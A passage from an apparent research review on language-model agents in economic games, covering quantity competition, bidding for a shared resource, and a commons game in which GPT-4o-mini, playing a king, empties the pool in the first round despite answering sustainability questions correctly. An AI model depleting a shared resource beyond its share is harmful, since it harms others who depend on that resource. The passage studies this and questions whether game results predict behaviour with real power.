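The payoffs suggest why the stronger agent might give up on matching the other. Suppose its b is 15 and the weaker agent's is 14. If both play selfishly, the stronger one produces (2 × 15 − 14)/3 = 5.33 units and earns 28.4. If both produce the same quantity, it can earn at most 28.1. Even this small advantage makes equal quantities slightly worse for it than selfish play, and the loss grows as the gap in b widens. Both could still gain from a deal in which the stronger agent produced more, but these agents seem to have treated equal quantities as the fair outcome. Similarly, in Colnaghi and colleagues' model, the strong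 player is the first to lose its reason to cooperate.

Some of the cooperation in this study followed instructions in the prompt. In a second game, where agents bid for a shared resource, one prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. Agents told to think only about the current round played selfishly.

### From a described game to real power

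The agents in these games held power only within a written scenario. A prompt described their position, listed their possible actions and usually gave a formula for their earnings, and the model replied with a choice. An agent that really controlled a budget or computing time that other agents needed would rarely have its options listed so clearly, and its choices would have consequences outside the conversation.

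A model's output in one setting can be a poor guide to its behavior even in a very similar one. GPT-4o-mini answered all of Borah's test questions about sustainable withdrawals correctly, but when it played the king, it emptied the pool in the first round. Teo's largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but hardly ever cut its contribution when the prompt announced the final round. Teo suggests that the model was recalling how to play that type of game rather than working out what to do at that point. A model with real power would have no familiar game to recall, so how much it takes as king in a described game might not predict whether it would take more than its share of a real resource.
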